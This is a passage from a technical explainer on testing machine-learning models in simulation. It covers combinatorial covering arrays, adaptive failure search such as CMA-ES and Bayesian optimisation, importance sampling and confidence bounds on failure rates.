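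The condition about the other factors is easy to overlook. In the six-test array, tests 2 and 3 are the only ones that change both A and B, and both also change C. A robot that fails only when A and B change while C stays at its baseline would therefore pass all six tests. This failure requires only two changes from the baseline, but its interaction order is three because it also requires C to stay at its baseline level. The six tests contain 660 of the 960 possible triples (69%), and this triple is one of those they miss.

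One very harmful level can also make many of an array's tests uninformative. If changing A always makes the robot fail, as the strongest blur did in RoboCasa-Shift, the tester learns nothing about the other nine factors from tests 2, 3 and 4.

Covering arrays suit simulators partly because someone who renders a mug already knows that the right answer is "coffee mug". Ordinary software testers often struggle to work out the correct output for thousands of unusual inputs.

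### Which combination caused the failure?

Suppose only test 2 of the six-test array fails. That test contains 45 pairs of settings, and 30 of them are ruled out as the cause because they also appear in tests that passed. The other 15 appear only in test 2. They include A and F both changed, B and E both changed, and A changed with G at its baseline. Any of the 15 could be the cause, and repeating the six tests would not narrow the list.

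Colbourn and McClary (2008) studied two kinds of array that solve this problem. In a *locating array* for a single faulty combination, the set of tests that contain a combination $T$, written $R(T)$, is different for every $T$, so the pattern of failed tests matches only one suspect. The six-test array lacks this property, since $R(T)$ contains only test 2 for all 15 suspects.

A *detecting array* meets a stricter condition. For any two different combinations $T$ and $U$, some test contains $T$ but not $U$. If $U$ is the cause, that test passes, which rules out $T$. A tester can then cross off every combination that appears in a passing test, leaving only the cause.

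A covering array of strength 3 is always a detecting array for one faulty pair. If $T$ and $U$ are different pairs of settings, $U$ has at least one setting that $T$ lacks. If that setting is another level of a factor in $T$, no test can contain both pairs. Otherwise it belongs to a third factor, and the array includes a test that combines $T$ with a different level of that factor. In both cases, some test contains $T$ but not $U$, so the 13-test array for triples can identify any single pair that causes failures.

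This reasoning assumes that the results are reliable. If the system succeeds by chance even once in a scene that contains the harmful pair, the tester would wrongly rule out that pair as the cause. Some scenes may also be impossible to build, such as one with the camera inside a wall. *Constrained locating arrays for combinatorial interaction testing* (2018) and *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (2021) adapt the two designs to systems with forbidden combinations.

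### How many conditions does a software failure need?

Testing every pair or triple of settings is a good use of time if failures rarely need more than two or three conditions to occur together. Most of the evidence comes from conventional software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to hold together to trigger each failure in 329 error reports from a NASA system for handling scientific data. They compared the results with earlier counts for medical devices, the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server.

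The table gives the percentage of failures that need at most the stated number of conditions. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* added the last two rows. Researchers planted the errors in the aircraft collision-avoidance software, while the other errors arose naturally.

| Software | 1 condition | 2 conditions | 3 conditions | 4 conditions | 5 conditions | 6 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
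| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

Testing every pair would have triggered nearly all the known failures in medical devices but barely half of those in the collision-avoidance software. Every failure needed six conditions or fewer. NIST (2016) later reported that no one, including its own researchers, had found a failure involving more than six parameters. The general pattern, which NIST calls the *interaction rule*, is that most failures involve one or two factors and progressively fewer involve three or more.

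These percentages cover only the failures that somebody found. In *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, Kuhn and Reilly (2002) counted the browser and server bugs and warned that people may have been finding the easier ones. A bug that needs eight conditions could sit in the same software for years without being reported. Their counts are also approximate, because some server reports listed a whole configuration when perhaps only one or two settings mattered, and some browser reports named a single function that may have set several conditions. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls gave enough detail to count conditions.

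NIST recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance and calls this "effectively exhaustive". But its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* acknowledges that no such test set is guaranteed to find every defect.

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest that failures depend on few conditions because programs branch on few variables. They cite an analysis of 7,685 branching statements in aircraft software, in which 74% depended on one variable and 94% on at most two. A neural network combines thousands of input values in each prediction and has no comparable branches written by a programmer, so this explanation gives little reason to expect the interaction rule to hold for learned models.

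### Levels and chance in learned models

A covering array treats every factor as a short list of values. For a continuous factor such as brightness, the tester must divide the range into bands and test one value from each, assuming that the model behaves the same throughout a band. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo consider this assumption reasonable for much ordinary software if the tester chooses the bands well. It is harder to accept for a robot policy like the one in RoboCasa-Shift, where even tiny camera turns changed some outcomes.

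The earlier robot fails when brightness and camera angle are both within a particular 1% of their ranges. An array with five levels per factor covers every pair of the chosen values, but those values will probably all lie outside the critical bands. Dividing each range into 100 bands would solve the problem, but it would take at least 10,000 tests (100²), about as many as random sampling takes on average to hit the same combination. NIST advises testers to keep the number of values per factor below about ten.

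The guarantee is also weaker when failures are random. If a pair of settings makes a robot fail 30% of the time, an array that contains the pair once has a 70% chance of missing the failure. Nine independent trials would reveal it with 96% probability. Instead of repeating one scene nine times, the tester can use an array of higher *index*, in which every combination appears at least $\lambda$ times and the other factors vary between appearances. Such an array also helps in testing an image classifier that always gives the same answer to the same picture, since its failure may depend on a pose or texture that nobody listed as a factor.

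### Does coverage of a dataset predict errors?

Researchers have also applied t-way coverage to data instead of planned tests. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, asked whether a classifier makes more errors on images with combinations of features that were absent from its training data. They listed the $t$-way combinations in the test data, $C_{\text{test}}$, and in the training data, $C_{\text{train}}$, and calculated the share of the test combinations that training never included:

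$$\frac{|C_{\text{test}} \setminus C_{\text{train}}|}{|C_{\text{test}}|}.$$

They trained a small network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. Each image had four factors: the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, how dark the image is on average, and which of 25 regions it falls into when another network compresses it. An image counted as covered if each of its six pairs of factor values appeared together in at least one upright image.

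| Rotation | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images | Uncovered images out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% | 161 |
| 30° | 76% | 51% | 375 |
| 45° | 49% | 18% | 1,683 |
| 60° | 31% | 10% | 2,126 |
| 90° | 21% | 9% | 3,152 |

At each angle, the classifier did worse on images with missing pairs. But full coverage did not predict success. At 90°, more than two thirds of the images were covered, yet the classifier got only 21% of those right. Rotation mattered most, but it was not one of the four factors.

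Cody and colleagues also found that, across the seven angles, accuracy was lower when the rotated data contained fewer of the upright data's combinations. They presented this as evidence against critics who had found no link between coverage and error. The evidence is rather weak, since rotation can lower both accuracy and the number of shared combinations. The share of new combinations in the rotated data, which seems the more natural predictor of error, stayed between 5% and 10% with no clear trend. The correlation between accuracy and shared combinations disappeared when they left out the compressed-image factor.

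Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, extended the work to six datasets, including measurements of wine, rice and tumours. They split each test set into correctly and incorrectly classified examples and compared how many of the training data's combinations were missing from each part. The two parts differed in almost every case. Redefining the features with metric learning, which moves examples of different classes further apart, increased the difference in 10 of 18 comparisons, left it about the same in 5, and reduced it in 3, all on the rice data.

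Part of the difference would appear even if errors were random, because an accurate classifier makes few errors and a small group of examples contains fewer combinations than a large one. The results fit this explanation well. The difference grew with accuracy and nearly vanished only for a classifier that was right 48% of the time, so the groups of examples it got right and wrong were almost equal in size.

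### What happens beyond pairs

Learned models seem to have no equivalent of the software table, which sorts failures by the number of conditions required to trigger them. Two studies from 2026 come closer by testing every combination of settings in a small factor space.

In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) tested five classifiers for tasks such as reading traffic signs and detecting objects in driving scenes. For each classifier, they combined three changes at six levels each, including no change, and measured accuracy under all 216 combinations. They then trained a random forest, a predictor made of many decision trees, on only the 91 combinations with at most two changes and used it to predict accuracy on the other 125.

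Over 90% of the predictions for all 216 combinations were within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy. That figure overstates how well the method predicts new combinations, because it includes the 91 used for training. If all the larger errors fell among the other 125, up to 17% of those predictions could have been off by more than 10 points. Arif and colleagues report an aggregate error below 7% over whole regions of the factor space, though for one task it reached 10.9 points where all three changes were strong. They also repeated the experiment with four changes, and in both versions, training on the combinations with the fewest changes gave better predictions than training on the same number of random combinations.

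Average accuracy under three or four changes therefore seems to depend largely on effects visible with one or two. This is some support for a version of the interaction rule, but it may not be possible to predict which individual images will fail, even when the average is predictable.

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) gave four models 1,500 questions about photographs and tracked each question as the photograph, the wording or both were altered. It used five kinds of image change, such as blur, and five kinds of text change, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This made 40 single changes and 400 combinations of one image change with one text change. For the two strongest models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, 26% to 29% of the questions that passed every single-change test failed under at least one combination. About 90% of the failures recurred in a second run, so chance explains little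 of this.

In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when only the image was slightly blurred, and when only the question was changed, with mild character errors like those scanning software makes. With both changes, it answered "Brown". Only four of the 400 combinations made it fail on this question, and all four paired blur with character errors.

Wan and Wang also tested pairwise covering arrays. They described each combination by four factors, the kind and strength of the image change and the kind and strength of the text change. An array needs 25 tests to cover all pairs of these factors, because the two kinds of change alone have 5 × 5 combinations. The table shows how many of the vulnerable questions different sets of 25 tests found.

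| Choice of 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array, average of 64 arrays | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

The arrays did better than random tests but missed nearly half of the vulnerable questions, which is consistent with their guarantee. A failure that needs both slight blur and mild character errors has interaction order four, because it depends on particular levels of all four factors. A pairwise array tests blur with character errors once, at one of 16 combinations of strength. Four of those combinations fail for the question about colour, so an array would find the problem about a quarter of the time.

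A tester could instead treat the altered image as one factor with 20 levels and the altered question as another. The same failure would then have order two, and covering all pairs would be certain to trigger it, but only because that requires running all 400 combinations. A claim that a test suite covers every pair therefore means little unless the tester lists the factors. In a simulator, "lighting" might be one factor with a dozen settings or three factors (brightness, colour and direction), and pairwise coverage guarantees less when it is split into three.

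Testing the strongest changes first beat even the best of the 64 arrays for every model, because failures were more common under those changes and an array also tests mild ones. However, testing the strongest changes first does not guarantee that a model will pass under milder ones. Among questions that also passed all 25 full-strength combinations, 14% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL still failed under some weaker combination.

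## What can adaptive search find, and what does it leave unknown?

A covering array fixes every test before the first one runs, so the tester keeps rendering harmless scenes even when early results suggest where the model is weak. *Adaptive search* uses earlier results to choose the next scenes. A program proposes a few scenes, scores each by how close the model came to failing, and uses the scores to propose scenes likely to bring the model closer to failure. It repeats this until it finds a failure or runs out of budget.

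The score has to be more detailed than pass or fail, because otherwise every scene gets the same score until the first failure. For a classifier, the tester can use the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If it drops from 95% to 60%, the model still passes, but the tester can see that the last change was harmful. For a self-driving car, the score can be the smallest distance between the car and a pedestrian during the simulation.

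### How an evolution strategy works

An evolution strategy needs only these scores from the model. A widely used version, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), draws each batch of scenes from a bell-shaped distribution. It then moves the distribution's centre towards the most harmful scenes in the batch and stretches the distribution along the directions that led to them.

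Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels and gives the correct one probability $p = 0.9 - 0.5ab$, where $a$ is how much the light is dimmed and $b$ is how far the camera is turned, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier is wrong when $p$ falls below 0.5. A one-factor sweep from $a = b = 0$ would measure $p = 0.9$ everywhere, because one factor is always zero. The search starts at $a = b = 0.2$ and draws four scenes.

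| Dimming | Camera turn | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.820 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.825 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.875 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.885 |

The search keeps the top two rows and takes their average, (0.35, 0.45), as the new centre. Those scenes lay (0.2, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.3) away from the old centre. Multiplying each scene's two steps together and averaging the results gives (0.04 + 0.03)/2 = 0.035. Because this is positive, the next batch will tend to raise both factors together. (The full algorithm also blends this with the previous spread, gives better scenes more weight and adjusts the overall step length.) After more rounds the centre approaches (1, 1), where $p$ is 0.4 and the classifier fails. The search can therefore exploit an interaction without estimating it.

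### Errors close to correctly classified images

In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (2021), Madan, Pfister and colleagues used CMA-ES to look for errors near images that a classifier had labelled correctly. They rendered about half a million images of 3D objects in 11 categories, with 1,000 images of each object. Every object had the same plain material and every scene the same background, so the classifier could not use either to identify an object's category.

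The camera has ten parameters: three each for its position, the point it faces and its upward direction, and one for its field of view. Each light has eleven, for position, aim, colour and size. A scene with $n$ lights therefore has $11n + 10$ parameters. The researchers used one to four lights, giving 21 to 54 parameters. They drew the training and test scenes from the same distribution, so the test did not feature kinds of scene that had been excluded from training.

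Their method, CMA-Search, starts from the camera or light settings of a correctly classified image. In each round it renders a batch of nearby scenes, all within the training distribution, and ranks them by the classifier's output probability. It stops at the first misclassified image or after 15 rounds.

| Model | Accuracy on random scenes | Error found by changing the camera | Mean camera change | Error found by changing the light | Mean light change |
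|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |

The search found an error for 71% of the images that ResNet18 had classified correctly, with a mean camera change of 1.83% of the camera parameters' range. For the ViT, it succeeded 85% of the time. Rendering is slow, so each percentage comes from 20 starting images, repeated ten times. Differences of a few points therefore mean little.

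Finding an error somewhere was easy, since at 75% accuracy, ten random scenes would include at least one error 94% of the time. It is more surprising that the errors were so close to images the model got right.

The study compares search with random testing but does not isolate interactions. CMA-Search changes several parameters at once, and Madan and colleagues did not report which of those changes were needed to produce an error. In some cases, shifting the camera along a single axis might have been enough. A tester could check by undoing the changes in the failed scene one at a time, then in pairs.

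The researchers also plotted the camera settings of the misclassified images. The errors were spread across camera positions, viewing directions and fields of view, with no clear pattern. Unlike human errors, they did not cluster in unusual or upside-down views. However, the plots show each camera property separately, so a pattern that depends on a combination of camera and light could be missed.

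### Why high accuracy doesn't prevent nearby errors

Madan and colleagues ran a simpler experiment in which each data point was a list of 20, 100 or 500 numbers, all between −10 and 10 for one class and between 20 and 40 for the other. Models classified more than 99% of random test points correctly, but CMA-Search, now allowed up to 1,500 rounds, found an error near almost every correctly classified point unless the training set was extremely large. Models needed almost 100 times as much training data to be robust with 100 numbers as with 20. With 500 numbers, even 10 million training points were not enough.

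A classifier can be almost perfectly accurate on random points even though attacks on it almost always succeed. One invented example adds up 100 numbers and chooses the lower class if the total is below 400, although a cut-off of 1,500 would separate the classes perfectly. Random points from the lower class have totals centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 58, so only about one in a trillion reaches 400 and is misclassified. But raising every number by 5, or to its limit of 10 if that is closer, takes a typical point past 400 while keeping it within the lower class. A one-factor sweep from the same point would find no error, because changing one number can add at most 20 to the total.

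Plots of the trained models fit this explanation, showing errors in a continuous zone beside the class boundary rather than in isolated spikes. Madan and colleagues could not make the same plots for the rendered objects, whose true category boundaries are hard to define, so the explanation is less certain for images.

### Bayesian optimisation

CMA-ES carries forward only a summary of past scenes. *Bayesian optimisation* keeps every result and fits a statistical model to them, usually a Gaussian process, which gives each untested scene $x$ a predicted score $m(x)$ and an uncertainty $s(x)$. If higher scores mean the model is closer to failing, a common rule called GP-UCB tests the scene with the largest value of

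$$m(x) + \kappa\, s(x).$$

A larger $\kappa$ sends more tests to regions the tester knows little about. Fitting the statistical model takes extra computation and gets harder as factors are added, so the method suits slow simulations with few factors.

*Where World Models Break* (2026) compares search methods on world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will develop. Each run could test 64 of 12,016 candidate inputs. GP-UCB, an adaptive method, reached the chosen failure threshold (a score of 1.60) in 40.6% of runs, and random search did so in 10.9%. The size of this advantage depends on the threshold. Averaged over 16 thresholds, the success rates were 47.4% and 25.5%. The best scores per run were much closer, averaging 1.547 for GP-UCB and 1.512 for random search.

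### Gradient search through a renderer

If the tester can calculate how each scene parameter affects each pixel, and how each pixel affects the classifier's output, the chain rule gives the most harmful direction directly. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, built a *differentiable renderer* that supplies the pixel part of this calculation. To search over lighting $U$, they repeat the update

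$$U \leftarrow U - \gamma\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial I}\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial U},$$

where $I$ is the image, $\gamma$ is the step size and $C$ is a cost that falls as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label. By changing only the lighting, they made a classifier label a T-shirt as a miniskirt.

One calculation gives the slope for every parameter, whereas a tester who sees only scores needs about one extra rendering for each. The renderer could handle more than 100,000 variables, enough to adjust the shape of an object point by point. To make the derivatives manageable, the researchers assumed matt surfaces, distant lights, and light that travels from source to object to camera without bouncing off anything else. The renderer therefore cannot produce a failure that depends on glare from a shiny table.

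Gradient search also requires access to the inside of the network, and it can't handle a factor such as the choice between five car models, which has no slope. Even with smooth factors, the slope at the starting scene can be uninformative. In the example where $p = 0.9 - 0.5ab$, both slopes are zero at $a = b = 0$, so gradient search would never leave the baseline. CMA-ES would, because it tries scenes where both factors have changed. Madan and colleagues tried gradient descent through a differentiable renderer and found that it struggled to find errors. They attributed this to the small number of parameters in their scenes.

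### Starting from a covering array

A search also needs starting points, and a covering array can supply good ones. In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated car that detects vehicles and pedestrians with a neural network. They varied 16 properties of a street scene, including the colours of parked cars, a pedestrian's clothes and walking speed, and fog. With the continuous properties divided into four levels, there are about 31 billion combinations, but 47 tests cover all 2,562 pairs of levels.

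After those 47 tests, the researchers kept the colours and other discrete settings from the most promising scenes and searched over the continuous ones with *simulated annealing*. This method makes a random change and keeps it if the score improves. If the score gets worse by $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ falls as the search goes on. Accepting some bad steps early on helps the search leave a region where no small change improves the score.

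Ordinary collisions were easy to find, so the target was a near miss or a collision at very low speed. The researchers ran three strategies 20 times each, with 200 simulations per run. On average, random sampling ended furthest from the target, a covering array followed by random sampling came closer, and a covering array followed by annealing came closest. They did not try annealing without the array, so the experiment doesn't show whether annealing does better with the array's 47 simulations than without them.

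In a later experiment, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, counted the failures found at each stage. A pedestrian steps out in front of a parked car, and the test varies the speeds, the car's position in its lane, the parked car's model and several colours. The array's 195 tests covered every triple of the four properties the researchers expected to matter most, and pairs for the rest.

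| Requirement | Failures in 195 covering-array tests | Further failures in up to 300 annealing simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of the whole car | 67 | 5 |
| Performance of the sensors | 65 | 8 |
| No sensor fault leads to a fault in the whole car | 67 | 12 |

These figures don't mean that annealing is worse at finding failures, because it started only from scenes that the car had passed, beginning with the narrowest pass, and had to turn them into failures. For the first requirement, it succeeded from five of seven starting scenes. It is hard to say how much the guidance helped without a comparison that gives random sampling the same 300 simulations.

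### How much better is search than random sampling?

*Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) compares adaptive search with random sampling for testing the object detection models that a robot uses to locate screws when it repairs old laptops. The researchers altered photographs of laptops by adding a soft-edged patch of colour, described by seven numbers for its position, size, softness and colour. Their search used a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the best candidates so far, to find small patches that made detection worse. The search and random sampling each made 20,000 evaluations per image in each run.

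| Detection model | Failures with search | Failures with random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on black screws only | 26.3% | 9.9% |
| Trained with other objects added | 23.3% | 6.4% |
| Trained with screw fixtures added | 10.4% | 1.5% |

Search therefore produced about three to seven times as many failures, with smaller patches. The percentages cover the 40 candidates kept at the end of each run, not all 20,000 evaluations. The colour patches only imitate changes in light or wear.

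In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues (2026) asked vision language models to describe rendered scenes of a car's interior. They used a genetic algorithm to vary the driver's pose, the luggage, the seat belt and the light, and report up to ten times the failure rate of random generation.

Some reported gains from adaptive search combine the effect of guidance with the effect of making more attempts. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, applied CMA-ES to robot models in simulation. Their score measures how far the robot's movements depart from its normal ones, with a large bonus if the task fails. The model π0.5 failed 4% of the time in ordinary scenes, 35% with randomly rotated objects and 86% with rotations chosen by the search. But the search could try 500 samples (ten in each of 50 rounds) and select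 among them, while the 35% is an average over random rotations. The most disruptive of 500 random rotations would also have been worse for the robot than the average one. *Eva-VLA* searched over rotation, lighting and printed patches separately, so its results don't show how these combine.

No search method works best on every task. *DreamTest* (2026) uses learned models of a simulator to predict which tests are worth running, and compares several search algorithms that use those predictions. Local search worked best on a parking task, while ranking a fresh pool of candidate tests worked best in a driving simulator called DonkeyCar. In DonkeyCar, searches that started from known failures used much of their test budget replaying those failures.

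### A found failure has no rate attached

Adaptive search can find scenes in the simulator where the model fails, but finding one doesn't show how often people would encounter such scenes, because the search specifically looks for failures.

Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, illustrate the difference. They train a random forest on the results so far and test the candidate scene with the highest value of

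$$\alpha\, p_{\text{fail}} + (1-\alpha)\, d,$$

where $p_{\text{fail}}$ is the predicted chance of failure and $d$ is the scaled distance to the nearest scene already tested. The distance term discourages near-copies of a known failure, and $\alpha$ grows from near 0 to at most 0.85 as the test proceeds. Their approach lowered the measured success rate of the robot model GR00T N1.6 from 64.4% to 34.7%. The robot model had not changed, only the choice of scenes.

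Adaptive sampling can also raise the measured success rate. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) ran a scripted robot arm in 10,000 scenes spread evenly over eight factors, and it succeeded in 33.3% of them. It succeeded in 63.9% of another 10,000 scenes, which were concentrated where the earlier success rate had been between 30% and 70%. The pooled rate of 48.6% depends on how many scenes came from each stage.

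A search may also find scenes that no system could handle. Tuncali and colleagues note that many simulated collisions are of little interest to designers, for instance because the other car was moving too fast to avoid. Their third requirement excludes these by counting only failures linked to a sensor fault.

### Why an unsuccessful search proves little

A search that finds no errors may have stopped too early or gone in the wrong direction. In their experiment with lists of numbers, Madan and colleagues repeated CMA-Search ten times on one model that had seemed robust. It found errors for 14% of starting points on average, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points between runs, so a single run could have given a very different impression of the model.

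Testing can guarantee that no failures were missed only if there is some limit on how quickly the score can change. Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1, the model fails when its score drops to zero, and the score changes by at most 3 per unit of distance. A scene with a score of 0.3 then rules out failure at every point less than 0.1 away. With two factors, an 8 × 8 grid of 64 scenes would rule out failure everywhere if every scene scored at least 0.3. With ten factors, a score of 0.3 rules out failure only within a ball of volume $2.55 \times 0.1^{10}$, so the tester would need at least 3.9 billion scenes with that score.

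Usually nobody knows such a limit for a large network in a simulator. For robots there may be no useful limit, since turning the camera by two degrees or less changed the outcome of some episodes in RoboCasa-Shift.

Isolated failures are the hardest for adaptive search to find. Suppose the earlier robot, which fails when brightness and camera angle are both within a particular 1% of their ranges, gets the same score in every other scene. CMA-ES then cannot rank one scene above another, gradient-based search gets a gradient of zero, and Bayesian optimisation can only spread its tests out. All three need about as many scenes as random sampling, which takes 10,000 on average to find the failure. The earlier cow classifier is equally hard to search if its score stays constant until both cues are gone.

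Adaptive search can find failures that occur only in a narrow range of conditions. In *Eva-VLA*, π0.5 failed 98% of the time on one set of tasks when Liu and colleagues drew object rotations from the distribution that their CMA-ES search had found. When they made that distribution ten times as wide, the failure rate fell to 18%. CMA-ES could presumably find this small region because the robot's movements had begun to change before the task failed.

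### Turning a search into a failure rate

To estimate a rate, the tester first has to say how often each scene should count. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scene $x$ in the conditions of interest. Once the search has found where failures occur, the tester draws a new sample from another distribution, $q(x)$, which visits those places more often. The more $q$ over-represents a scene, the less a failure there counts:

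$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $f$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. This is *importance sampling*. It gives the right answer on average because

$$\sum_x q(x)\, f(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \sum_x p(x)\, f(x),$$

provided that $q$ gives some probability to every failure that can occur under $p$.

Suppose a score leads the search to a failure of the robot with the two critical 1% bands. If all scenes are equally likely, the robot's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The tester draws a box around the failure, covering 2% of each factor's range and containing both bands. The tester then samples 1,000 new scenes, half from the box and half from the whole factor space.

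The box fills 0.04% of the space, so the new sample visits each scene inside it about 1,250 times as often as uniform sampling would. A quarter of the 500 scenes from the box fail, or about 125. Each counts as 1/1,250 of a failure, and the estimate is

$$\frac{125}{1{,}250 \times 1{,}000} = 0.0001.$$

The estimate's standard error is about 8% of its value. Uniform random sampling would need about 1.4 million scenes to be as precise. At fifteen seconds per scene, that would take 248 days instead of about four hours.

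The same weighting can correct Kim's pooled sample. Half of it came from the whole factor space, so no scene is under-represented enough to need a weight above 2. The 10,000 concentrated scenes could not give an overall rate by themselves, because they all contained at least one obstacle and weighting cannot recover results for obstacle-free scenes that were never run.

*Multilevel splitting*, another method for rare events, uses the score directly. The tester runs random scenes, keeps the 10% that come closest to failure, and makes small random changes to them to produce new scenes that are at least as close. Each repetition raises the threshold. If failure lies at the fourth threshold, its probability is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 scenes at each step, the standard error would be about 27% of the estimate if the scenes were independent. It is larger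 in practice because the new scenes resemble the ones they came from.

### When the estimate goes wrong

The most serious error comes from a failure region the search missed. Suppose the robot also fails in a second region, far from the box, that fills one thousandth of the factor space. The true failure rate would then be 0.0011, eleven times the earlier figure.

Only the 500 scenes drawn from the whole space can reveal this region, and there is a 61% chance that none of them falls in it. The tester then reports an estimate of 0.0001, which is far too low but looks precise because its standard error is only 8%. If one scene lands in the region, it counts as two failures, and the estimate jumps to about 0.0021. The method is still correct on average, but most testers who ran it once would get the low estimate. The standard error doesn't reflect the missed failures because it is calculated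 from the same scenes that missed the region.

Drawing all 1,000 scenes from the box would be worse, because the estimate would miss the second region every time. Multilevel splitting can fail in a similar way if the scenes that survive the early steps all lead towards one kind of failure, because the later steps then never reach another kind.

Counting the scenes from the search as an ordinary sample would exaggerate the failure rate, because CMA-Search stops at its first error and every successful run therefore ends in a failure. It is safer to finish the search, fix $q$ and then draw new scenes.

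The estimated failure rate also depends on $p$, which the simulator does not supply. For driving, Tuncali and colleagues point to research that builds statistical models of human drivers from road data and uses them to sample rare events. A tester without such data often treats all settings as equally likely. If the robot's warehouse has the critical brightness 5% of the time instead of the assumed 1%, the actual failure rate from the two bands is five times the estimate. Running more scenes with the wrong $p$ will not reveal this error.

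## What failure rate can a finite sweep rule out?

A tester can learn little about how often the model fails from a search that finds no failures. If a random sample contains no failures, however, the tester can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, provided they drew the scenes independently from a stated distribution, such as one that makes every combination of levels equally likely. The calculation needs no score and no assumption about how factors interact.

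### The rule of three

Suppose the model fails in a share $p$ of the scenes in that distribution. A random scene passes with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent scenes all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. If the failure rate were 1%, a run of 3,000 clean scenes would happen about once in 12 trillion attempts, so a clean run is strong evidence against a rate that high. By convention, testers reject every rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

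$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$. Since $\ln 0.05$ is about −3, the limit is roughly $3/n$, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 3,000 clean scenes, the limit is 0.1%.

The 95% *confidence* describes the method, not this particular model. Whatever the true failure rate is, a tester using this method will report a limit below it at most 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this model fails less than 0.1% of the time. That probability would also depend on how plausible each failure rate was before the test.

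Small samples put only weak limits on the failure rate. Most robotics studies report success rates from only about 20 to 40 physical trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). A robot that succeeds in all 20 trials could still have a failure rate of 13.9%, and 40 trials without a failure lower that limit only to 7.2%.

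*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies the same formula to a system that uses language models to turn plain English into formal engineering models. All 604 test cases ended without an error, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.5%. The paper restricts this claim to cases drawn from the mixture of four back-end models in the test.

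### When a few scenes fail

If $k$ of the $n$ scenes fail, the tester looks for the highest failure rate that would still give $k$ or fewer failures 5% of the time. That rate solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

This is the one-sided *Clopper–Pearson* limit. With $k=0$ it reduces to the formula for a clean sample.

| Failures in 3,000 scenes | Observed rate | Upper limit |
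|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.35% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% |

The limit holds for any sample size. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves this for the equivalent lower limit on a success rate. The upper limit on the failure rate falls below the true rate only if the sample has so few failures that the chance of getting that many or fewer was below 5%. The overall chance of such a sample is therefore also below 5%, usually by some margin because the number of failures must be a whole number.

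A common shortcut, the *Wald interval*, instead adds and subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error from the observed failure rate. If the sample contains no failures, that standard error is zero, so the interval implies that the model never fails. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests policies trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, uses Clopper–Pearson because it doesn't depend on a large-sample approximation.

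Reports should also state whether a limit is one-sided. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, divides the 5% between an upper and a lower limit. For 3,000 scenes with no failures, this split raises the upper limit from 0.10% to 0.12%.

### Why an OFAT sweep earns no such limit

For the 41 scenes of an OFAT sweep with ten five-level factors, the formula gives a limit of 7%. But a model could pass all 41 scenes and still fail whenever two or more factors differ from the baseline. It would then fail in the other 9,765,584 scenes, which make up 99.9996% of the factor space.

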